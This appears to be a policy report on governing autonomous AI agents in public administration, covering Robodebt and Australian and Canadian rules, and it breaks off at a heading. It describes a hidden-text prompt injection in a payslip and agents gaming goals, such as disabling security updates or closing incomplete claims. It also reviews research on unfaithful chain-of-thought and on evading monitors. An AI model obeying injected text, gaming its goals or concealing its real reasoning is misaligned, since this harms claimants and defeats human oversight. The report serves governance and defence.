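# Autonomous AI agents in government: accountability, limited access and the power to stop them

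## What AI agents do in government and what can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through software tools, with limited human direction. Agentic AI is a broader term for systems of one or more agents, often working together on long tasks. Governments already use AI widely to answer questions, summarise documents and help officials write. Agents also act on records, money and services. The stakes are higher when an agent approves benefits, which can determine whether somebody can pay the rent, than when it sorts letters to save a clerk time. The question for public administration is whether agencies can delegate such work under rules that tighten as the risk grows. Any answer has to cover who is accountable for the agent, how people oversee it, how much access it has, how the agency keeps testing it, and who can stop it while it is running.

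### How an agent works

Most current agents rely on a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in its training data. The model cannot open a database or move money by itself, so other software does this for it. The software gives the model a goal, a description of the situation and a list of tools, such as a records search or a payment system. The model writes a plan and then a request to use one of the tools. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. This cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is complete, or until the agent reaches a limit or a step that a person must approve. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the federal administration, describes the cycle as "perceive, reason, act".

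An agent also needs memory and credentials. Short-term memory holds what has happened so far in the task, and long-term memory carries information from one task to the next. A credential is a password, key or token that a program uses to prove its identity and what it is allowed to do. If the agent has no credential for the payment system, its payment requests fail, whatever the model writes. So an agency can decide in advance what the surrounding software will carry out, even though it cannot fully predict the model's output.

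A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it produces an answer and leaves a person to act on it. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom similarly distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use, from agentic AI, which connects to other software and takes actions. If the payment date is wrong, a chatbot misinforms the claimant, while an agent pays them on the wrong day.

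Older automation in government also acts without human approval, but it follows fixed rules, such as paying a set amount if income is below one figure and rent is above another, so the same facts always give the same result. An agent can start from an abstract objective and work out how to achieve it. *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI* gives the example of a hospital system that wants fewer delayed discharges. This flexibility makes agents useful for untidy work but harder to audit. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that administrators can trace an unexpected result from a database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce. Auditors can at least read fixed rules, though such rules don't guarantee lawful treatment, as Australia's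 Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts showed.

### One claim in a benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI agent handles 10,000 claims a week. The agent can read records, draft letters, change addresses and release payments. A man who has moved to a more expensive flat applies for help with the rent and uploads his lease and two payslips. His claim passes through five steps.

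| Step | What the agent does | Can the office undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the form, the lease and the payslips | Nothing to undo: the step only reads |
| 2 | Looks up his record and compares the income there with the payslips | Nothing to undo: the step only reads |
| 3 | Drafts a letter asking for a missing third payslip | Yes, until somebody posts it |
| 4 | Once the payslip arrives, replaces his old address with the new one | Yes, if the system has kept the old address |
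| 5 | Works out the award and releases the first payment | Not reliably: the office would have to recover the money |

The last column describes only the office's systems, and correcting a record there may not undo the harm to the man. The office can restore an address in a second, but that doesn't help if a stranger has already opened a letter about his income. If the payment is too high, the office has to reclaim money that he may have spent in good faith. If the agent wrongly withholds the payment, the man may still lose his tenancy after the mistake is corrected, so withholding it is not always safe either. Even the reading steps carry some risk, because they reveal private information to the agent and expose the agent to any hostile text in a document.

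The harm an error can do also depends on how many claims the agent handles. At 10,000 claims a week, an error in one claim in a hundred would mean 100 wrong results a week. A fault that affected every claim would reach about 2,000 people within one working day, assuming a five-day week.

### What sets government apart

A bank or an insurer could run much the same agent as a benefits office. The first difference is that the benefits office gets its power from legislation, which authorises a minister, an agency or a particular officer to decide claims and limits how they can delegate that authority. Because software holds no public office, if the agent in effect sets the award, somebody must be able to show who legally made the decision and that this person or body had the power to make it.

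Someone who dislikes a bank's automated service can change banks, but only one office pays this benefit, and people who need it often cannot wait. Claimants therefore rely on reasons and appeals for much of the protection that competition gives customers in a market. In most democracies, a person who loses a benefit can ask why and challenge the answer before a reviewer or a tribunal. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but fluency is no evidence that the explanation matches how the system reached its result. If it doesn't match, an appeal against the stated reasons is of little use.

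Public bodies must also keep records. The Digital Transformation Agency lists this obligation among the foundations of an agentic system, along with privacy, access controls and auditability. Besides the final letter, a reviewer of the rent claim would need to know which documents the agent read, which tools it used, what they returned, which version of the model was running and whether a person approved the payment.

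### Failures and safeguards

Some failures are ordinary mistakes, such as a misread payslip. In a system of several agents, a mistake can spread. If one agent extracts the wrong income figure, the agent that calculates awards may treat it as fact. Other failures occur when an agent pursues a goal too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. A benefits agent told to cut the backlog might close incomplete claims instead of writing to the claimants.

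Attackers can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them. Suppose one of the payslips contains a line in white type on a white background, stating that the income check is complete and that the payment should go out at once. A clerk would not see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may act on it, as researchers have shown in attack experiments. The person who planted the line has no power to release a payment, but the agent does. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program tricked into using its access for someone who lacks that access.

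One safeguard is an accountable owner, a named person or post that answers for what an agent does, including actions nobody asked for. In the benefits office, this might be the head of housing claims. The role means little unless the owner can also restrict the agent or switch it off.

The level of human oversight can vary. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests prior approval for sensitive actions, such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications. It also recognises a human out of the loop, where people only audit the agent periodically and check samples of its work afterwards. Under the Australian approach, a clerk would approve step 5 of the rent claim before the agent carried it out. To catch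 errors, the clerk needs enough time and information, and must be willing to disagree with the agent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead clerks to approve actions out of habit.

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. An agent processing a claim, for example, might receive a credential that opens only that claimant's record and expires when the claim closes, instead of permanent access to the whole database. The rule limits what the agent can do if someone fools the model, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

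A stop mechanism is any means outside the agent's control of pausing it, cutting off its access or ending it. For example, an office can revoke an agent's payment credential, so that it can no longer pay but may still read and draft. The Digital Transformation Agency describes a "supervisor agent" that triggers a kill switch when the system crosses set thresholds. A supervisor agent could react faster than any official, but it is itself an AI agent, so the office would still need a way to stop the whole system that doesn't depend on either agent. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. That requires rollback, which returns records and systems to their earlier state and works only if the office has kept that state.

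Rules are risk-based when safeguards rise with the likely harm, with the difficulty of reversing an action and with the agent's autonomy. Here that could mean logs and sample checks for reading, a watching clerk and an automatic notice to the old address for address changes, and prior approval for payments. The case for this approach is partly about cost, since a clerk who has to approve every database search has less attention left for the payments. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) argues that matching controls to the risk of each use helps governments avoid both misuse and inaction. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies.)

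The six cyber security agencies give stricter guidance. They tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process would be safer than automating it. Read literally, this would rule out the benefits agent at step 1, because payslips are sensitive. The disagreement is over whether strong enough safeguards can make a high-risk task acceptable, or whether some tasks are, at least for now, unsuitable whatever the safeguards.

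### How far governments have got

In *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) explained why officials from several governments had formed it. They wrote that agents could bring real value to public services, but that capabilities are developing faster than the governance needed to keep them safe. The members have different laws and administrative traditions and do not expect agents to develop in the same way everywhere. They want to work out what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice, which suggests that no settled model exists yet.

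Current use is mostly cautious. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, including public bodies, companies and universities. None gave agents unrestricted autonomy. The organisations concentrated on structured tasks where people could check the outcome and where errors were limited or reversible, and many set checkpoints where the agent had to wait for a person. One government department uses an agent to sort correspondence and determine which legal provisions apply to a query. The sample is not representative, because it includes only organisations that agreed to be interviewed, and careless ones may have been less willing to take part. Still, the pattern is consistent with the World Economic Forum's (2026) view that using agents for high-volume, rule-based functions can bring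 visible benefits fairly quickly without excessive risk.

The public already uses some government AI services. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, cite Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat interface, and similar efforts in Abu Dhabi and Estonia. They also warn that the terminology is confused, pointing to a review which found that most of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government did not specify the system they studied.

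That confusion makes adoption figures hard to interpret. Official counts mostly cover AI of every kind. The OECD found AI in use in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 member countries, but its data cover 2023 and 2024, before the current wave of agents, and leave out Germany and the United States. US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025, up 69% in a year, according to Brookings, and nearly 60% of those with a known status were still in pilot or pre-deployment. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes that NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425 without any major change in what it was doing, and that the federal count excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. New Zealand's figures are more relevant because they identify agentic AI separately. The Government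 Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counted 545 uses, 167 of them operational, in 59 organisations, and ranked agentic AI as the third most common technology, ahead of machine learning.

Many government agencies are probably trying AI agents, but few seem to use them widely. Surveys that ask about agents directly come largely from companies that sell them, and their results vary widely. Route Fifty (2026), in *Most government leaders say they outpace private sector on AI adoption*, reported that 82% of US government organisations in a survey by the research firm IDC had adopted AI agents. Salesforce, which commissioned the survey, states that IDC questioned 118 people across federal, state and local government. Google Cloud put the share at 55% in a survey of 251 public sector leaders. Workday, in *New Research*, found only 13% of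 US federal leaders using agentic AI broadly across departments. These numbers can all be accurate, since an agency with one small trial may say that it has adopted agents. IDC itself found that few agencies had moved beyond pilots, according to a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Over 80% of US government agencies already use AI agents*.

Some governments want to move much faster. The United Arab Emirates plans to shift half of its federal operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), a French summary of a trade-press report. The target and the first batch of agentic services, which the Cabinet approved in May 2026, came before the rules on what an agent may do. In August, more than 100 officials met to begin, among other things, the groundwork for deciding which tasks the state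 may give to an autonomous agent.

Most OECD countries also had few binding controls on AI of any kind at the start of this period. All 36 countries in the OECD's data had some guardrails, often guidelines or ethical principles. But only 14 required a risk assessment before an AI system went into use, 11 carried out audits afterwards, and 8 had a channel for citizens to give feedback or complain.

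## Australia: from Robodebt to a standard for agents

Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how much harm automated action can do when nobody takes responsibility for its legal basis, years before any government published rules for AI agents. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019 to find and recover overpaid benefits. Its software compared income data from the Australian Taxation Office with the income people had reported to the welfare agency, and the department raised debts against people who could not explain a difference.

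Robodebt was simple automation, not AI, and its software divided, subtracted and compared figures by fixed rules. The case matters for AI agents because the software's output led directly to demands that hundreds of thousands of people pay money, while the ministers and officials involved never properly settled whether those demands were lawful.

### How averaging created false debts

Under Australian social security law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the Taxation Office's figures usually covered a longer period, up to a full year. According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the scheme spread the income evenly over that period (income averaging), treated the result as the person's fortnightly earnings, and compared it with what the person had reported.

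A hypothetical casual warehouse worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then gets no shifts for the other 13. While out of work, she truthfully reports no income and claims a benefit, simplified here to $600 a fortnight less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Averaging treats her $26,000 for the year as $1,000 earned in every fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
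|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due for that fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of $5,850. If she had earned the same amount every fortnight, the average would have matched her real income. The method was therefore least reliable for people with casual or seasonal work.

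The department then asked the person to explain the discrepancy, and if they didn't give enough information, it decided they owed the money. In effect, people had to disprove a debt the government had no adequate evidence for. The department collected the money by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts.

According to Beach, the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme has instead cost the government more than $2.4 billion, and that some victims went without food or took their own lives.

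Ordinary software testing would probably not have caught the problem, because the program did the arithmetic its designers intended. An official who averaged incomes by hand would have produced the same unlawful debts. An agency testing an AI agent has to check the agent's results against the legislation, since the agency's own specification may be wrong.

### Who knew, and who answered for it

The Commonwealth has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. In November 2019, after a claimant, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt, the Federal Court declared the demand invalid with the government's agreement.

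Government lawyers had identified the problem five years earlier. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reconstructed what happened in its 2023 report, which Beach quotes at length. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services told the two responsible ministers in a minute that, according to Social Services, the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the minute and agreed that officials should develop the proposal.

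By early March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison knew the scheme still involved averaging, and that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed.

Warnings continued after the scheme began. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the Commonwealth kept using it. In the Royal Commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

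Consequences for individuals came late. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. In March 2026, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced the National Anti-Corruption Commission's (NACC) findings about six people referred by the Royal Commission. The NACC found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. The other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The NACC referred neither official to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Corruption law can address deliberate deception, but it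 is less suited to a minister or official who doesn't ask whether a scheme is lawful.

The Commonwealth has settled the victims' class action twice. The first settlement, in 2021, was worth about $112 million. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and these supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. For that claim, claimants must prove, among other things, that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million on top of the first, including $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share.

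Most people who lost money to an averaged debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or seek an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments will continue until March 2027 and individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on whether particular officials committed misfeasance. Beach thought that if they had, it would have been easy to hold the Commonwealth liable for their conduct.

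### Can a machine make a legal decision?

Even when a calculation is lawful, it may be unclear who made the decision. The Full Federal Court faced this problem in Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018). An officer at the Taxation Office had entered information into a template system, which generated a letter to a taxpayer. The letter appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement of his tax and the interest on it. He paid the sum, but the Taxation Office later pursued him for the remaining interest.

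The judges held, by two to one, that the Taxation Office had not decided to waive the interest. In the majority's view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no officer had reached it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to reflect how technology has changed the way agencies make decisions.

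In the hypothetical benefits office, the agent might send the rent claimant a letter saying that the office has cancelled his debt from an old overpayment. If no official had considered the matter, the office could cite Pintarich to argue that the letter did not bind it. The claimant would then bear the risk of the office's automation. He might also have trouble challenging an unfavourable letter under a law that lets courts review only "decisions". But the majority in Pintarich regarded the facts as unusual, so courts may not extend the ruling to a system that an agency has deliberately put in charge of claims.

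Legislation can remove some of this uncertainty. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the responsible department to use computer programs, under the head's control, to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. The head is therefore the legal decision-maker even for claims they have never heard of. This provision could not make Robodebt lawful, because averaging would have been unlawful whoever did it. AI agents also raise the question of how much an official must understand and be able to predict before an agent is under that official's control.

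The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework in late 2024. In March 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions in which computer programs use personal information. The rent claimant may learn from this general description that software was involved, but it won't explain his own result.

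### What binds agencies now

Federal agencies already have binding administrative rules for AI. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most departments and agencies. Under the criteria in the agency's *Appendix A* and the appendices that follow it, an AI use is in scope if it could cause more than insignificant harm, if it materially influences administrative decisions, or if it relies on personal information. The benefits agent meets all three criteria.

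Each use within the policy's scope must have an "accountable use case owner". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies until 15 December 2026, 12 months from the start of the policy, to appoint one. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to assess a use before deployment and monitor it afterwards. A high-risk use also needs supervision by a board or senior executive and a review at least once a year. The agency must report a high-risk use to the Digital Transformation Agency but doesn't need permission to go ahead.

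The Digital Transformation Agency issued rules specifically for agents on 4 June 2026, in its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. They are weaker than their wording suggests. Agencies "must" meet some criteria and "should" meet others, but "must" refers only to what is needed to satisfy the standard. The addendum is best-practice guidance that agencies "are expected to apply", and the binding policy does not require them to use the underlying technical standard. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, senior officials should consider "strongly encouraging" use of the technical standard, and an agency's register can list it as "not applied".

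The criteria cover the whole life of an agentic system.

| Stage | Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| Whole life cycle | Assign human accountability; provide human oversight; explain how the system makes decisions | Set up a layer that coordinates the agents; manage their memory |
| Design | Define goals; set the order of tasks; limit each agent's access and behaviour; build in self-correction, fail-safes and feedback | Choose and limit tools; define decision points; plan for growing complexity |
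| Data | Secure the exchange of data between agents | Route tasks to suitable agents |
| Training and model choice | Match the agent and model to the use | Weigh cost, capability and other trade-offs; choose suitable prompting methods |
| Evaluation | Test robustness and how agents interact with tools, their environment and memory | No separate recommendation |
| Integration | No separate requirement | Select suitable tools and communication protocols |
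| Monitoring | Monitor each agent and the whole system continuously | Set up a central "control tower" |
| Decommissioning | Securely shut down or reuse the system's resources | No separate recommendation |

Notes under each criterion suggest how to meet it, but the Digital Transformation Agency says they are not mandatory unless it specifies otherwise. It also excludes "automated decision-making" and robotic process automation from the technical standard's scope, although it includes AI products for administrative decisions. The averaging program behind Robodebt, the worst-known failure of automation in Australian government, would therefore probably fall outside the standard today, though an agency could choose to apply it anyway.

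### Responsibility for a chain of agents

Suppose the benefits office splits the rent claim between three agents. One reads the payslips, another calculates the award and the last releases the payment. If the first misreads $300 as $800, the other two may do their tasks correctly and still pay the wrong amount. The addendum distinguishes an agent's responsibility for a task from a person's accountability for the outcome. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends defining what each agent does, keeping records that link an outcome to an agent's actions, and holding a human accountable even when the agents make decisions by themselves over several steps. It also recommends settling who is accountable for data from outside systems.

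For the benefits office, this means the head of housing claims could not avoid questions by blaming the payslip reader. The office would also need records that show the error began with the payslip reader. If it kept only a record of the final payment and the last agent's summary, the head would be accountable for a mistake that nobody could trace.

The addendum requires a human either in the loop or on the loop. This is stricter than the Digital Transformation Agency's background material, which also accepts a human out of the loop. If the requirement applies to every step, a person at the office would have to supervise the agent's record searches, rather than let it search all week and then check a sample on Friday. How well human reviewers can do this work depends partly on how many cases they receive, as experience in the US Department of Agriculture illustrates.

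The Digital Transformation Agency says an agency must confirm that its data is good and secure enough for the planned level of autonomy before moving beyond early design or experiments. Robodebt shows why data quality depends on how the data is used. The Taxation Office's annual income figures could be accurate and still be unsuitable for calculating a fortnightly benefit.

Each agent must have its own identity, with access only to the information and tools it needs. The agent that reads payslips, for example, would have no payment credential. This is close to the detailed advice on least privilege from six cyber security agencies. But the criteria on choosing an agent's tools are only recommendations, as is the note in the integration criteria about keeping an audit log across agents and tools. An agency could therefore meet the access requirement but keep a poor record of how its agents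 used that access.

All the evaluation criteria are mandatory. The Digital Transformation Agency requires tests of whether agents cope with unexpected inputs, choose the right tools, stay within their limits and retrieve information correctly. It suggests comparing an agent's results with a set of correct answers, which have to come from people who understand the law. If the benefits office based those answers on averaged incomes, an agent could get a perfect score and still repeat Robodebt's error.

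Memory gets less protection. The standard only recommends that agencies decide what an agent may remember, how long it keeps the information and how to delete it. It also recommends protecting the memory from leaks and from "poisoning", in which false or hostile material enters the memory and affects later work. Yet it requires agencies to evaluate how agents interact with memory, so an agency could have to test a memory without having firm rules on retention. If the agent in the benefits office noted during one man's claim that his employer "often inflates payslips", the note could influence his colleagues' claims months later.

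The provisions on stopping an agent are also less firm than they first appear. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the addendum, it promised that authorised staff would be able to pause or stop a system if risks emerged. The design criteria require fail-safes, but the agency mentions automatic rollback and minimum technical requirements for kill switches in notes to a criterion, not as separate criteria. Its overview places kill switches and rollback under decommissioning, but the criterion for that stage covers only the secure shutdown of agents and the removal or reuse of their memory, tools and logs. An office could meet that criterion when it retires an agent and still have no quick way to stop one that is making wrong payments.

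### Can a model's stated reasoning explain a decision?

The addendum suggests that agencies explain an agent's decisions by recording the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes out before answering. It also suggests prompting the model to "think step-by-step" so that the agency can capture this text. The Digital Transformation Agency says the technique reduces errors and provides "greater transparency".

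The record is a reliable explanation only if it is faithful, which means the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the input and checking whether the effect appears in the written reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models wrote plausible justifications for wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

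Models trained to reason at length do better, but they can still leave decisive influences out of their stated reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may not apply to an agent that an agency buys today. They still show why an agency should test the reasoning of the model it plans to use before relying on it.

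Other evidence supports keeping the reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. When a task was hard enough to require written intermediate steps, models were much worse at keeping the relevant information out of the text. This is reassuring for long calculations, but less so for simple judgements, such as whether a payslip looks genuine, which a model may be able to make without writing anything down.

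Suppose the benefits agent rejects the man's payslip partly because of his neighbourhood, but its recorded reasoning mentions only an unclear date. A reviewer who reads the log would find a sensible explanation. The office is more likely to discover the problem if it reruns the claim with only the address changed. It could also have a fixed-rule program calculate the award, with the agent only gathering the inputs. The letter to the man could then give the income, rent and formula that produced the amount.

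The agent's written reasoning is still useful for finding errors. If it gives an income of $800 when the payslip shows $300, the reviewer knows where to look. But the reasoning is weaker evidence than a log of what the system read and did, because other software can create that log independently of the model. Reasoning logs might also expose personal information, in which case the addendum recommends a different auditable record.

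### How agencies behave

Australian agencies have so far used agents more cautiously than the addendum allows. In *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit*, Watson (2026), the Taxation Office's chief data officer, set out the principle that "accountability does not get automated". One of the Office's AI tools reads receipts, suggests which tax deduction each one supports and puts them in order for an auditor, who still decides whether each deduction is valid. The Office has selected seven priority uses for AI, including drafting letters, assembling evidence and preparing case profiles. In April 2026 it was still deciding what mix of bought and self-built agents it wanted.

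This caution partly reflects outside scrutiny. The Australian National Audit Office examined whether the Taxation Office's arrangements for governing AI were effective, and the Taxation Office accepted all seven recommendations (ATO, 2025). Watson's speech describes the Taxation Office's intentions, so it is weaker evidence than an audit of how staff use the tools.

The Taxation Office's chief information officer, Mark Sawade, predicted in September 2026 that people would eventually ask a personal AI agent to complete their tax return, and that this agent would deal with government agents. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports that Sawade considered the government "a long way" from this, mainly because it can't yet reliably establish whom an agent represents. Jonathon Thorpe of Services Australia, which now runs the country's welfare payments, raised the problem of who is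 liable if a citizen sets up an agent badly. He thought internal agents would be easier to manage. The addendum had told agencies three months earlier to assign responsibility for deploying them, but he said his organisation still had to work out who was responsible.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned about averaging in 2014. The department reports that staff check all AI outputs before acting on them and that it has no public-facing AI. By July 2026, it was piloting tools for building agents. APS AI Tracker follows changes in agencies' published AI statements. Its *Department of Social Services* lists the department's use-case register and accountable owners as still in development in September, three months before the deadline. The Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces workplace law, uses agents to help programmers. Its chief information officer told the research firm ADAPT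 that the technology was a productivity tool and "not a decision-maker".

These agencies reduce the risk by keeping agents away from the final decision. That fits the lesson of Robodebt about automated demands, but it means the addendum's rules for more autonomous systems have had little practical testing. This approach may also hide some delegation, because an AI system that sets the order in which an auditor sees receipts can influence the result even if the auditor signs it.

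### Does naming an owner create a scapegoat?

An accountable owner may end up taking the blame for a system they don't control. The head of housing claims doesn't train the model, and a supplier may update it without asking. The finance department limits how many staff check payments, and the minister may want the backlog cleared by June. If the agent then makes thousands of wrong payments, everyone else can blame the owner named in the register. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the blame for failures in complex automated systems can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but here a person protects the system by absorbing the blame.

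The opposite danger is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harmful outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. In Robodebt, one department designed the scheme, another held the legal advice, and Cabinet relied on a misleading proposal. A single owner with a duty to bring these pieces together might have forced somebody to answer the legal question.

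But Robodebt also had people who were formally responsible. The government's Cabinet Handbook expected ministers to take full responsibility for the accuracy of their submissions, and the departments had secretaries and chief lawyers. Naming another official would have changed little unless that person had received the legal advice and the tribunal rulings and had been able to stop the debt notices.

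Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. This helps to explain why naming an agent's owner is not enough. Holding the owner accountable is fair only if they had the information and authority to act differently. The forum must also be able to question others, including the supplier that changed the model and the executive who refused to hire more reviewers.

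Australia's rules provide only part of this. For high-risk uses, they add supervision by a board or senior executive, who is more likely to control budgets. But agencies can split the owner's accountability between several roles, and the owner can delegate the work to other staff. This may put technical and policy questions to the right people, or it may recreate the problem of many hands. The *Standard for accountability* requires owners to ensure that the use is on the register, assess its impact and monitor it, but gives them no explicit power to halt it. If the head of housing claims has to persuade a supplier or a more senior official before anyone can revoke the agent's payment credential, that supplier or official controls the risk and should share accountability for it.

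## Canada: limits set by the effect on people and the degree of autonomy

Canada has had binding rules on automated government decisions since 2019, before today's AI agents existed. Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving AI Regulation in Canada*, count its Directive on Automated Decision-Making among the first binding rules of this type. In May 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments, added a guide on agents. Under the directive, a department's duties grow with the effect a decision could have on people. The guide deals mainly with how much an agent can do by itself. An agent that only recommends benefit awards has little autonomy, but a wrong recommendation can still leave a claimant unable to pay the rent.

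### When to consider an agent

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says a department should consider an agent only if it has clearly defined the intended outcomes, set explicit boundaries on the agent's decisions and designated who is accountable, and if it can test, monitor and manage the risks throughout the system's life. In the benefits office, "reduce the backlog" would not be a clearly defined outcome, because an agent could achieve it by rejecting difficult claims. "Pay complete and valid rent claims within ten days" would be a better start.

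The Secretariat then describes four levels of autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting. The last column applies the same levels to the benefits office.

| Level | Scheduling a meeting | Handling a rent claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Suggests times; a person chooses one and sends the invitations | Lists missing documents; a clerk decides what to do |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval | Drafts a letter and recommends an award; a clerk approves both |
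| 3. High autonomy | Books the meeting from a general instruction, logs its actions and notifies the user | Sets the award, releases the payment and notifies a clerk |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes, reschedules within set limits and refers exceptions to a person | Watches for changes in income, adjusts the award within set limits and refers unusual cases |

At level 4, the man's rent support could fall because his employer reported a bonus, without anyone at the office opening his file that month. The levels are illustrations, and the Secretariat attaches no separate duties to them. It advises that agents are often best suited to narrow internal work with limited permissions, where public servants make the final decisions. For benefit claims, this advice suggests using the first two levels.

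### Bounded autonomy and recoverability

The guide adds two principles for agents to Canada's existing principles for generative AI. Bounded autonomy means setting tight limits in advance on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. Each agent should have a visible label, such as "read only" or "draft only", and a short list in plain language of what it can and cannot do. The agent's accountable owner also answers for any agents it creates to help with a task.

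Recoverability means staff can redirect, pause or stop an agent and quickly return the affected systems to a safe and stable state. The Government of Canada advises departments to design for the possibility that someone will eventually compromise an agent, a tool or a credential. If staff can't fully undo an action, they should have previews, approvals and ways to correct the result. Lawyers should also identify uses where an agent would be inappropriate because its actions can't be reversed. The benefits office would therefore need legal advice before launch on whether an agent may release money that the office can't reliably recover.

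Managers can measure recoverability by how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix an error and how many cases are affected. In the benefits office, a fault in every payment would affect about 42 people if staff stopped the agent after ten minutes, compared with 2,000 if it ran for a full working day.

### The practical rules

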